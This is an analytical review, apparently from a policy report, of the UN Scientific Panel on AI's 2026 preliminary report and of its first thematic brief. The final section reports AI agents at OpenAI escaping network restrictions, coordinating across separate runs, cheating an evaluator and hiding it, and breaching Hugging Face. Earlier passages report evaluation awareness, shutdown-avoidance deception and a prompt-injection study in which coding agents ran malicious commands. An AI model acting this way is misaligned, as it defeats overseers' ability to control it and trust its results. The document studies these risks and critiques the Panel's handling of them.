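The panel members could hardly have avoided using company evidence. Ressa told reporters that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share". But the members could have marked the findings that depend on company evidence, so that officials would know which claims no outsider had been able to check.

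#### Outside review

Nobody outside the Panel and its support staff appears to have reviewed the draft. Neither co-chair mentioned any reviewers in June or July, and the members wrote in the report that wider consultation was still to come. The members are allowed to consult external experts informally, a power that governments added only in the third revision of the resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

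Panel members also had little time to check the text themselves. The report cites an Associated Press story dated 1 June, and members had signed off by 19 June, so they had less than three weeks to check the last additions.

Some of the references suggest that the checking was hurried. In the box on languages, two entries with different authors and titles give the same web address, so at least one entry must be wrong. In the chapter on child safety and flourishing, the members claim that generative AI can help manage the mental health crisis if people use it only where it is reliable. They cite a French government page about a national mental health campaign, which is weak support for a claim about how well AI works.

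In the next sentence, they write that the American drug regulator has approved several AI assistants and that more than half of American psychologists use them. They cite a psychiatrists' association for the approval and the regulator for the psychologists' use, so they seem to have swapped the two references.

The report's main findings do not depend on these passages. But a health ministry might well want to follow up the claims about therapy, and one outside specialist reading the chapter would probably have caught the mistakes.

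### What consensus cost

Ressa told the General Assembly that the members agreed across national lines on most issues, though there were "moments of hair-tearing frustration". She said the hardest part "was not the differences between nations". The members had roughly a month to argue about the content.

Any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a sentence. Ressa said that such dissent "stays visible", presumably to the other members, because the published report contains no dissent.

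The most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa called the resulting text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which suggests that some members are more worried than the text shows.

That is probably true, but consensus removes the most optimistic claims too. A member who expects AI progress to slow down, or who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated, also had to compromise and may find the report too alarming. Nobody outside the Panel knows how many such members there are. By calling the text a floor, Ressa implied that the real situation is probably worse, but the 40 members did not sign a statement saying so.

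In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous". This does little to clarify how far they agree.

In the report's introduction, the Panel describes its task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel smoothed over the disagreements. That criticism is fair for disagreements between members, but the Panel was more open about conflicts between studies. On employment, for example, it cites one paper that found AI was already reducing work for young people in some occupations and another that found only small effects.

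Readers also need to know how confident the members are. IPCC reports use standard terms tied to probabilities, so "likely" means at least a 66% chance. The AI Panel's members wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader could take "may" to mean one chance in three or one in a thousand, and a government would prepare very differently for each. If the members cannot agree on a probability, they could publish the range of their estimates.

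### Safeguards against outside influence

Ressa called interest in the Panel's work healthy but distinguished it from interference. To prevent interference, she said, members keep their disclosures of interests up to date and follow confidentiality arrangements. The people who support them have limited roles, and the members strictly control who can attend meetings or see documents. Members who suspect undue influence raise it with their colleagues.

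Panel members serve in a personal capacity as UN "experts on mission", a status for people who do a job for the organisation without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their Panel work from any government "or other source", according to the United Nations' preliminary report. The promise covers employers, so Joëlle Barral may not take orders about that work from Google DeepMind, nor Andrei Neznamov from Sberbank. But it can't remove the influence of a salary, because employees usually know without being told which findings their employer would dislike.

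The report mentions products from several companies that employ panel members. The executive summary's first example of a benefit is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. In the box on open-source AI, the members call Meta's Llama models "powerful" and list Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, citing a company post for GigaChat.

These choices are easy to defend, since AlphaFold is one of the best-known uses of AI in science and the box also includes models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. But readers cannot tell whether the members who work for these companies helped write the passages.

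In the report's section on independence, the Panel does not mention recusal, the practice of leaving a discussion in which one has a stake. Recusal would be hard to combine with the rule that every member may attend every meeting. Under that rule, a Meta employee can attend while colleagues discuss whether companies like Meta have too much power. With so little time, letting every member attend was probably still the right choice, since more people could spot mistakes. The Panel could keep the rule and bar members only from drafting or deciding on passages that directly concern their employers.

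Other scientific bodies do more to check their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues describe three approaches:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

The AI Panel has not published its members' declarations, and its FAQ does not identify anyone who reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish them in full, set up a standing committee and adopt rules on recusal. The committee matters most, because a declaration does little unless someone acts on it. Unpaid members would lose some privacy if their declarations were published, but their main jobs are already public, and a government that dislikes a finding will look for members' outside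 ties anyway.

#### What the EU and Britain asked

The EU and Britain asked the most detailed questions about independence and method on 19 June. The co-chairs answered about half of them.

| Question | Asked by | Answer from the co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| How does the Panel manage conflicts of interest in practice? | EU | Members keep disclosing their interests. Nothing on who reviews the disclosures or when a member must step aside |
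| Can members' employers see internal discussions? | EU | Confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on access |
| How do members settle disagreements? | EU and Britain | They negotiate, and no one has a veto, because of the sign-off agreed after Madrid |
| How will the Panel avoid bias when it consults outside experts? | EU | None |
| What is the method, and will the Panel publish it? | Britain | Bengio had already described the meetings and groups. Nothing on publication |
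| How did members and non-members share the drafting? | Britain | Ressa called the drafting "collective" but did not mention non-members |

Pakistan also asked for safeguards because large technology companies play a big part in AI research. Ressa replied that the UN had chosen the members for balance and that they served as individuals. Neither point covers a member who works for one of those companies.

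The question about non-members matters because some did contribute. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, announced that "several members of the Mila community" had helped create the report. Mila did not name them or explain what they did, and the report's list of support staff includes only people from the UN. Their help may well have improved the report, but because they came from a co-chair's institute, the Panel should have credited them and described their work.

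### Who runs the secretariat

The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine of them work in the UN's digital office, including its head, Amandeep Gill. They coordinate the work, raise money, organise meetings and handle communications. Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body, helped draft and edit the text.

The other nine are rapporteurs, a title usually given to someone who records and summarises discussions. Three work for UNESCO, two for the ITU, two for the UN human rights office, one for the industrial development agency and one for the peacekeeping department.

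The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's FAQ describes the secretariat's role as "enabling". That covers "substantive support as requested by the Panel", which in practice has included help with drafting. Oweke recalls that governments had expected only administrative and logistical help, and that they preferred to draw on a working group of UN agencies that deal with AI rather than put the digital office in charge.

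The arrangement does not break the UN General Assembly's resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate" support from across the UN system. Twelve of the 21 staff come from parts of the UN other than the digital office. But the digital office coordinates the staff, finds the donors and deals with the press, although some governments did not want one office in charge.

The UN took some care to protect the report's independence. The three people who helped draft it answer to the Panel on content and wording, and to their university only on administrative matters. The report gives no such assurance about the rapporteurs, most of whom come from agencies with their own AI programmes.

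Oweke describes a rivalry between UN agencies, which makes the report's praise for a UN-based platform more awkward, even if the Panel's members wrote every word. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the scientific work and the secretariat, partly because the digital office has its own policy role. A separate secretariat would be expensive for a body with little money, but the Panel could start by publishing what each staff member did.

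### Who pays

The secretariat acknowledges in the report that the Panel could not have done its work without its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the list of donors omits the amounts and any conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind. A donor that lent a meeting room would look the same as one that paid for most of the flights. The resolution calls for publication "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names probably falls short of that.

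They also find it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of power depends on three rich governments and a private fund with roots in the technology industry. They stress that this is not evidence that the donors influenced the report.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary, takes a milder view of the same donors. Because rich countries have most of the money and computing power, it treats their support as realistic, provided they share skills and control rather than only promoting their own priorities.

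Tucker and colleagues suggest a pooled fund, in which donors would not choose what their money supports. No government could then claim a particular meeting or thematic brief as its own. But the Panel would still depend on the same few donors and have to worry about losing them. Adding more donors, including some developing countries, would do more for its independence, even if their contributions were small.

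### Compared with the IPCC and IPBES

The Panel works much faster than the two best-known scientific bodies that advise governments, and it gives governments much less control. Oweke compares it with both the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature.

| | AI Panel | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | One year | Six to seven years | Three years |
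| Who sets the rules | The Panel itself | A plenary of governments | A plenary of governments |
| Do governments review drafts? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do governments approve the summary? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert review | None reported for the first report | Several rounds | Extensive |

#### What speed gains and loses

AI changes too quickly for a reporting cycle of several years. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the systems would handle tasks about 35 times as long after three years and more than a thousand times as long after six. An annual report also falls behind, since task length would grow roughly three to eight times in a year, but it can still be useful to a government. The Panel described Claude Mythos Preview 85 days after Anthropic announced it.

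Research on other subjects in the report moves more slowly. Researchers need years to find out how AI companions affect children or whether a law has reduced discrimination, and an assessment of their work does not go out of date in a few months. The Panel could update its chapter on AI's capabilities every year and spend longer reviewing chapters like these.

#### What independence gains and loses

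Keeping governments away from the text let the members write things that some governments, likely including the United States or China, would probably have tried to remove. In the executive summary, they reported how much of the world's AI computing power those two countries hold, and warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture".

But Oweke warns that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments can produce findings that policymakers ignore. In the IPCC, government officials have to read the drafts and explain their objections, but nobody in the American government had to do this for the AI Panel's report.

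Outside scientists can review a draft without governments having a say in the text, and the review need not take years. The International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year and still takes comments on a draft from outside advisers. The Panel went without such a review in 2026 because of its first deadline, but its annual schedule leaves time for one.

It is also too early to expect procedures as developed as the IPCC's. According to Bommasani, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair commissioned an independent review of the IPCC's whole process in 2010, when the IPCC was already 22 years old. Outside review of a draft is a much smaller step. The Panel would need 14 specialists to have two for each of the seven chapters, and it could give them three weeks to comment and publish its replies.

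## July 2026: the preliminary report and its reception

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for the preliminary report, the central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also concluded that evidence about AI arrives later than governments need it, that AI's benefits depend on local conditions, and that AI agents are harder to govern than earlier systems. The evidence cited for these findings includes a randomised trial, but some references do not match the claims they are cited for.

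### Capabilities and safeguards

The preliminary report measures progress mostly with benchmarks, standard tests for AI models. The scores come from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Test | What it measures | Earlier top score | Latest top score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
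| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning at PhD level | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

A high test score does not show that a model can do a job, so the members also used METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The task length that leading models could manage had been doubling every 6.6 months, and since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months. Epoch AI combined about 40 benchmarks into one index and also found that progress has been almost twice as fast since April 2024. Newer models exceeded these figures within months.

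The Panel cannot say how far safeguards lag or whether the gap is growing at a steady rate, because nobody has an index of safety to compare with these curves. Its members instead explained why AI is getting harder to test. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and a model may have memorised the answers during training. Many models now get nearly full marks, so the tests no longer distinguish capable models from better ones. The members also cite Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that models often detect when someone is evaluating them.

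The same problems could affect the scores in the table, but the members did not apply their warning to their own chart. If models had already seen some of the questions, part of the rise comes from memory. This probably changes the size of the rise more than its direction, because memory cannot explain the report's most striking results.

The preliminary report's box on Claude Mythos Preview describes previously unknown software flaws that advanced models found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in code that automated tools had run five million times. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel's members called this a 1,000% surge, but their figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%.

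The members did not say whether this ability was helping defenders or attackers more, which is what a government responsible for hospitals and power grids would most want to know.

### What changes with AI agents

Most oversight of AI assumes that a person checks a system's output before it takes effect, but an agent that can make payments may send money to a fraudster before anyone checks. The members wrote that adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically help. They suggested using people for decisions that involve great uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of context.

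The most practical evidence comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), who hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read, such as documentation. The agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A company whose agents read outside documents therefore cannot assume that the agents will follow only the company's instructions.

The members also looked at how much agents can speed up AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The members added that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Their source is the blog post by Google's chief executive, so the figure presumably describes only Google.

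The panel's references are weakest on the most serious danger, losing control of AI. In the governance chapter, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, but it cited *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper that cannot show which methods existed in 2026. For its claim about models that lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, it cited a review from May 2024, which is older than the best-known experiments on the subject. Both claims are probably right, and the International AI Safety Report better supports the one about control, but a sceptical government will check these references first.

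The chapter on AI science is also too confident about the future. Its main takeaway is that the field is moving towards agents that work in networks and "ultimately, self-improving systems". At the launch, Bengio, who signed the text, expressed a less certain view that fits the evidence better. He called self-improvement "just one plausible scenario", said progress could also stall the next month, and described himself as agnostic, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

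### Evidence that comes too late

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Bengio told reporters that a study of how AI affects jobs takes one or two years, and that the models improve in the meantime. A government that waits for the study will therefore learn how an older generation of AI affected employment.

The two conflicting studies on jobs that the members cited cover different countries. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages in Denmark.

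The members treated this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That conclusion goes too far because the American figure covers only young people in the most exposed jobs, so the difference may come from who the researchers studied. The members were more careful about jobs when they listed the gaps.

Forecasts for the whole economy vary even more. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Goldman Sachs forecast a 7% increase in world economic output over the same period. In Korinek and Suh's (2024) model of an economy that automates everything, output rises about tenfold while wages collapse.

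The members offered a survey by Karger and colleagues (2026) as a middle estimate, but described its main result in two ways. In the text, AI contributes about 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030, while in the footnote 1.2% is productivity growth from all causes, which would leave much less for AI. It is unclear from the report which one the economists meant, and a finance ministry would plan differently for each.

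People have also started using chatbots for therapy and companionship before researchers have established whether this is safe. The members put the share of American adults who do so at 24% or more. They wrote in the executive summary that chatbots that flatter their users have been linked to "documented deaths". The deaths are real, but the evidence in the main text that chatbots contributed to them comes largely from lawsuits and from a mother's testimony to the US Senate about her 14-year-old son. Courts had yet to test many of these allegations.

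To shorten the wait for evidence, the Panel suggested that developers share anonymised data on how people use their systems and that governments collect incident reports, as they do in other industries where mistakes can kill people. Both measures could reveal a dangerous product sooner than a journal article would, though neither would settle how AI affects wages.

### Where AI helps

The best evidence that benefits depend on how people use AI comes from a randomised trial in Türkiye. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. In practice sessions, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had no AI. The tutoring version reduced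 this harm.

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both versions worked. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial also shows why access alone is a poor measure of benefit.

The Indian screening programme, which relied on an existing care network, tested more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The members also cited a study in Kenya, led by panel member Bilal Mateen, in which AI support for clinicians improved outcomes.

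Another health example is harder to defend. The members described an AI assistant in a "national digital health application" that sorted patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". They did not name the product, the company or the country. They cited a trade magazine article about SberHealth's assistant, which runs on Sberbank's GigaChat model. Sberbank employs panel member Andrei Neznamov.

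Nothing shows that Neznamov proposed the example. But the report compares his employer's technology favourably with a foreign competitor, and readers can learn whose technology it is only by following a reference. The Panel should have named the company and found better evidence than a magazine article, or left the example out.

Two other references in this part of the report are poor matches for their claims. For the claim that AI tools help when teachers are well prepared, the members cited a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops. For the claim that single-task AI is easier to govern than general-purpose AI, they cited a 2019 review about the politics of digital farming. The broader finding still holds because the Turkish and Indian evidence is much stronger.

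The executive summary also exaggerates in places. It says automated laboratories have made the discovery of new materials more than ten times faster, but the main text says they produce more than ten times as much data. A laboratory can collect a lot of data without finding a useful material.

### Persuasion, elections and languages

The chapter on human rights describes some of the strongest experiments in the report. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive on political questions, and that instructions to the model could add another 27%. Between 15% and 40% of the claims from models optimised this way were probably misinformation, and people found false claims as persuasive as true ones. In one experiment, a model shifted opposition voters' positions by up to 25 percentage points.

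These results come from controlled studies in which people had agreed to talk to a chatbot. In a real campaign, voters can close the chat, and they also hear from friends, journalists and the other side. The experiments show that a company or party could build a persuasive system, but they provide much less evidence about how many votes it would win.

In the report's second part, the members wrote that there are documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections, but in a box on elections they wrote, more accurately, that experts disagree about such cases. Their most dramatic example is Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled. That case mainly involved claims that a social media platform had promoted one candidate, and the platform disputed them.

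The most useful finding on culture is about languages. People speak more than 7,000, but AI models work well in only a few. Occhini and colleagues (2026), including panel member Anna Korhonen, estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems. A government or foundation that wants to support smaller languages could start with these and expect results fairly soon.

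The governance chapter is less useful for choosing a policy. The members counted more than 40 types of instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and found that few come with any measurement of whether they work.

### The gaps and the plan

The members named seven subjects on which they could not draw confident conclusions.

| Subject | What the Panel could not yet say |
|---|---|
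| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to growth for the whole economy |
| Jobs | What the overall effect on employment will be |
| Chemical and biological attacks by private groups | How much AI increases the danger, and under what conditions |
| Environment | How much energy, water and material AI uses from production to disposal |
| Supply chain | What the full effects are, from mining to discarded hardware |
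| Governance | Whether existing rules and codes work in practice |
| Individuals and society | How personal use of AI adds up to effects on culture and democracy |

The list of gaps is one of the most useful parts of the report, and it sometimes contradicts the rest. In the human rights chapter, the members warned that AI can wear away people's shared sense of reality, but they did not make clear how uncertain this was. In the list of gaps, they admitted that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI lead to such effects on a whole society.

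Each of the plan's seven subject areas has a chapter, but the chapters differ a lot in depth. The environment received the least attention. Biological weapons have no section and appear briefly in the executive summary, the box on Mythos and the list of gaps, even though Bengio told reporters that companies themselves worry about these weapons. The members probably had less to add on this subject because the International AI Safety Report covers it in detail.

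The Panel deferred several subjects to thematic briefs. It planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and mentioned space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets as further possibilities. It also postponed wider consultation with outside experts. No member recorded a dissent.

### The launch on 1 July

Guterres introduced the report to journalists at UN headquarters, with the co-chairs joining by video. He said that "the science is here" and that "we can no longer say we did not know". UN News (2026) centred its coverage on the first remark.

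Ressa summed up the findings as "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". To show the concentration of power, she cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Organisations in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies made 91% of all these models.

A reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether there was a limit to what a panel could achieve without making recommendations. She said that the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years ago, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue existed to turn science into policy. Ressa said that policy fails when governments wait for evidence and also when they act without it, and that they would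 need courage.

Neither reply really answered the objection. A clear account of the evidence did not make governments act quickly on climate change, and the co-chairs did not explain why AI would be different. Still, recommendations might not have helped either, since governments can ignore them just as easily.

The UN oversold the report in one respect. In its press release, Amandeep Gill said that the realities the report describes were now "independently verified". The draft had no known outside review, and the panel's members did not claim such certainty themselves.

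### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out. The Panel had an hour to present the report to the full meeting, immediately after the opening ceremony. In its programme, the United Nations called this the presentation of the Panel's "annual report", the term used in resolution 79/325. So the organisers treated the requirement for an annual report as met, regardless of the report's title.

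Sources disagree on attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, while the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports over 4,200 from more than 170 countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) states that the UN convened all 193 member states. The UN's own count of 163 national delegations is the safest figure for country attendance.

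#### What governments did with the report

Tanner and colleagues describe two government statements, which had little in common. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, spoke for the United States about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior official at the European Commission, said the world needed a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. According to Tanner and colleagues, neither speaker disputed any particular finding.

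The United States sent an adviser to the meeting, although five months earlier it had voted against appointing the Panel's members. Sending an adviser allowed it to take part without giving the meeting much political weight.

Many developing countries were more interested in money and skills. *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for international commitments with financing and measurable progress. In the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other participants put safety first. The Panel addressed both priorities but could not say how to divide a limited budget between them.

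At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for every AI data centre by 2030. The Panel had not recommended any of these. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the mandate of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

#### What the meeting produced

Expectations had been high. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Dialogue, hoped it would be "AI's San Francisco moment", according to the ITU. He was presumably referring to the 1945 conference where governments signed the UN Charter.

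The result was much more modest. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs published a summary of the discussions in which they noted "four areas of emerging convergence". They wrote that AI's promise depends on weighing opportunities against risks and on building "capacity, not access alone". They also pointed to lasting differences between countries in computing power, data and skills.

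This is close to the Panel's finding that the AI divide is about the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as access to it. The Panel probably helped spread that idea, but governments had been asking for capacity-building long before they saw the report.

Tanner and colleagues report that unnamed experts who met on 23 July to discuss the summer's AI summits had mixed views. Several thought the Panel had widened the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract and could not see what would follow from it. The experts also noted that the Panel has a three-year mandate, while governments have so far agreed to only one more Dialogue. After May 2027, the Panel could be producing reports with no Dialogue to discuss them.

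### Does the Panel leave people out of AI?

Tucker and colleagues had criticised the Panel's independence and methods. Salvaggio (2026), writing for Tech Policy Press, objected to the Panel's definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the definition leaves out the people who build these systems, and compares it with earlier definitions from the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

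| Definition | How people appear in it |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems have "human-defined objectives", and someone designs them |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", with no mention of design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", but someone designs the system |
| The Panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no objectives or designers |

Salvaggio worries that officials who think of AI as something that acts by itself will ask what it might do next and forget to ask who made it that way. He also dislikes the Panel's description of data as "experience", because it makes software sound like a person. He partly blames Bengio, whose warnings about catastrophe he considers useful advertising for the companies that sell powerful AI.

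He is right about the definition, but he stops quoting just before the members explain that this "experience" includes texts, images and code made by humans. The passage therefore does mention people as the source of the data, though still not as the builders.

The word "erases" in Salvaggio's title is too strong, because elsewhere the members were quite clear about who is responsible. They wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of models. In a box on education, they added that teaching people about AI cannot replace developers' responsibility. Salvaggio himself praises a sentence in which they trace harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

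He also complains that the Panel uses language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. This is partly true, since its best-known examples of benefits include AlphaFold and eye screening. But the tutoring system in Türkiye and the assistant for health workers in Rwanda both use language models.

His criticism applies better to another passage than to the definition. The members wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. Chatbots flatter people because companies trained them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A regulator who took the sentence literally would look for a flaw in the chatbot, when what matters is how the company trains it and which behavior the company chooses to reward.

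Bengio's view is closer to Salvaggio's than the article suggests. At the launch, two weeks before the article appeared, Bengio said that AI is not "some God-given thing" and that humans develop it "under societal rules and incentives", which they can change. If the members had put that sentence next to their definition, Salvaggio would have had much less to object to.

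## July to December 2026: the first thematic brief and the 2027 annual report

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised updates through the year, "with thematic briefs addressing developments as they arise". Between May and July 2026, partly while the members were still writing the report, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The next annual report was ten months away, so the panel covered the incident in a brief, which it released on 21 September.

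### How a brief differs from an annual report

A brief has no fixed deadline and can be published without waiting for six other chapters. In June the EU asked the co-chairs what they would do when AI moved faster than yearly reports, and suggested "rapid response assessments", according to UN Transcripts. The September brief, the first of these, came out about two months after the incident.

Outsiders know less about how the members checked the brief than about how they checked the preliminary report. In the press release for the brief, the Panel did not mention a sign-off, name the drafters or say whether any outside specialist had read the text. Oweke may be right that briefs receive less scrutiny than annual reports. But the preliminary report had no known outside review either, so the difference could be small.

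The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", the label UN bodies use for documents their editors have not finished. It promised to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones there. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, because members can correct a mistake within days. But an official who downloaded the brief in September will not know that a sentence has changed unless the Panel also explains each correction.

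### The breach of Hugging Face

During cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI, the agents got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the brief. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

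METR, which investigated the incident independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were apparently trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation more than they were trying to steal the answers.

#### Why the Panel chose it

The members regarded the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people might lose control of AI. Researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it is capable enough to pursue the goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

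That is only partly right. The agents broke into real systems, but they were in training and testing, and OpenAI had not released them to do this work for customers. The incident is still much stronger evidence than an experiment that researchers set up to provoke bad behaviour.

The incident was also unusually well documented. The members could use disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and earlier research, whereas for most incidents at AI companies, outsiders probably have only one company's account or none. The panel may only review existing evidence, so it has to choose cases where some exists.

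The timing also helped, because world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. AI "was everywhere" that week, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), and the Panel offered journalists interviews with its members.

#### What the members concluded

The immediate lesson the members drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not improving as fast as AI's capabilities. The lesson that worried them more was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

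Developers train agents partly by rewarding high scores. An agent may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself. Better security can close the gaps these agents used, but it does not change what they learned to pursue. The members warned that a more capable agent may find more loopholes and hide its activity better, so people may not be able to stop later agents as they stopped these.

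They also found that failures can spread across companies and borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This may be the most useful finding for a government without its own AI institute, since it suggests that even the best-equipped countries would benefit from sharing incident reports.

#### What they declined to predict

The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. They did not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen. They added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

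The first thematic brief is more open about disagreement than the preliminary report. It says that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others consider them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of their likelihood exists.

The Panel was less careful in its press release, which said in summary that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident cannot show that, even with the other research the members cited. The writers were evidently in a hurry, since they printed one sentence of a quotation from panel member Qinghua Lu twice.

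Panel members reviewed practices in other industries, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and offered them as options. The Panel made no recommendations. Lu mentioned incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but cautioned that they may not be enough for more capable agents. Offering options is a better approach than the preliminary report's statements about what "demands action", because a government can look up how each practice has worked elsewhere and decide for itself.

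### How critics received it

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. All three had also worked on the July critique of the Panel's independence. They asked why the Panel had chosen this case and treated it as a new kind of danger rather than a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight. In their view, the agents "did exactly what" OpenAI had built them to do. Harmful shortcuts were the logical result, they argued, because OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules.

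Their criticism of the brief's language is fair. The members included a disclaimer that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, for the benefit of the group. A log can show that an agent gave up a reward and produced the word "sacrifice", but not that it was willing. The members could have reported only the action and the word.

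Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say that this was not misalignment. Researchers use "misalignment" for a gap between what developers want and what their system does, whether or not the system has a mind, and OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to attack its own systems. Using the term does not excuse the developer. In the same disclaimer, the members traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment.

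The critics also wanted more about making companies pay for the harm they cause. The members called civil liability an established way to place some of the costs on those responsible, but said it was hard to apply to advanced AI. A court would have to decide what caused the damage and what counts as reasonable care, and some losses could be too large for one company to cover. The members couldn't tell governments to rely on liability without breaking the rule against prescribing policy, but they could have compared how liability has worked in other dangerous industries, as they did with incident reporting.

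The technical explanation may even help someone who sues. If researchers had already warned that a training method can produce agents that cheat, a company that used that method without strong precautions will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

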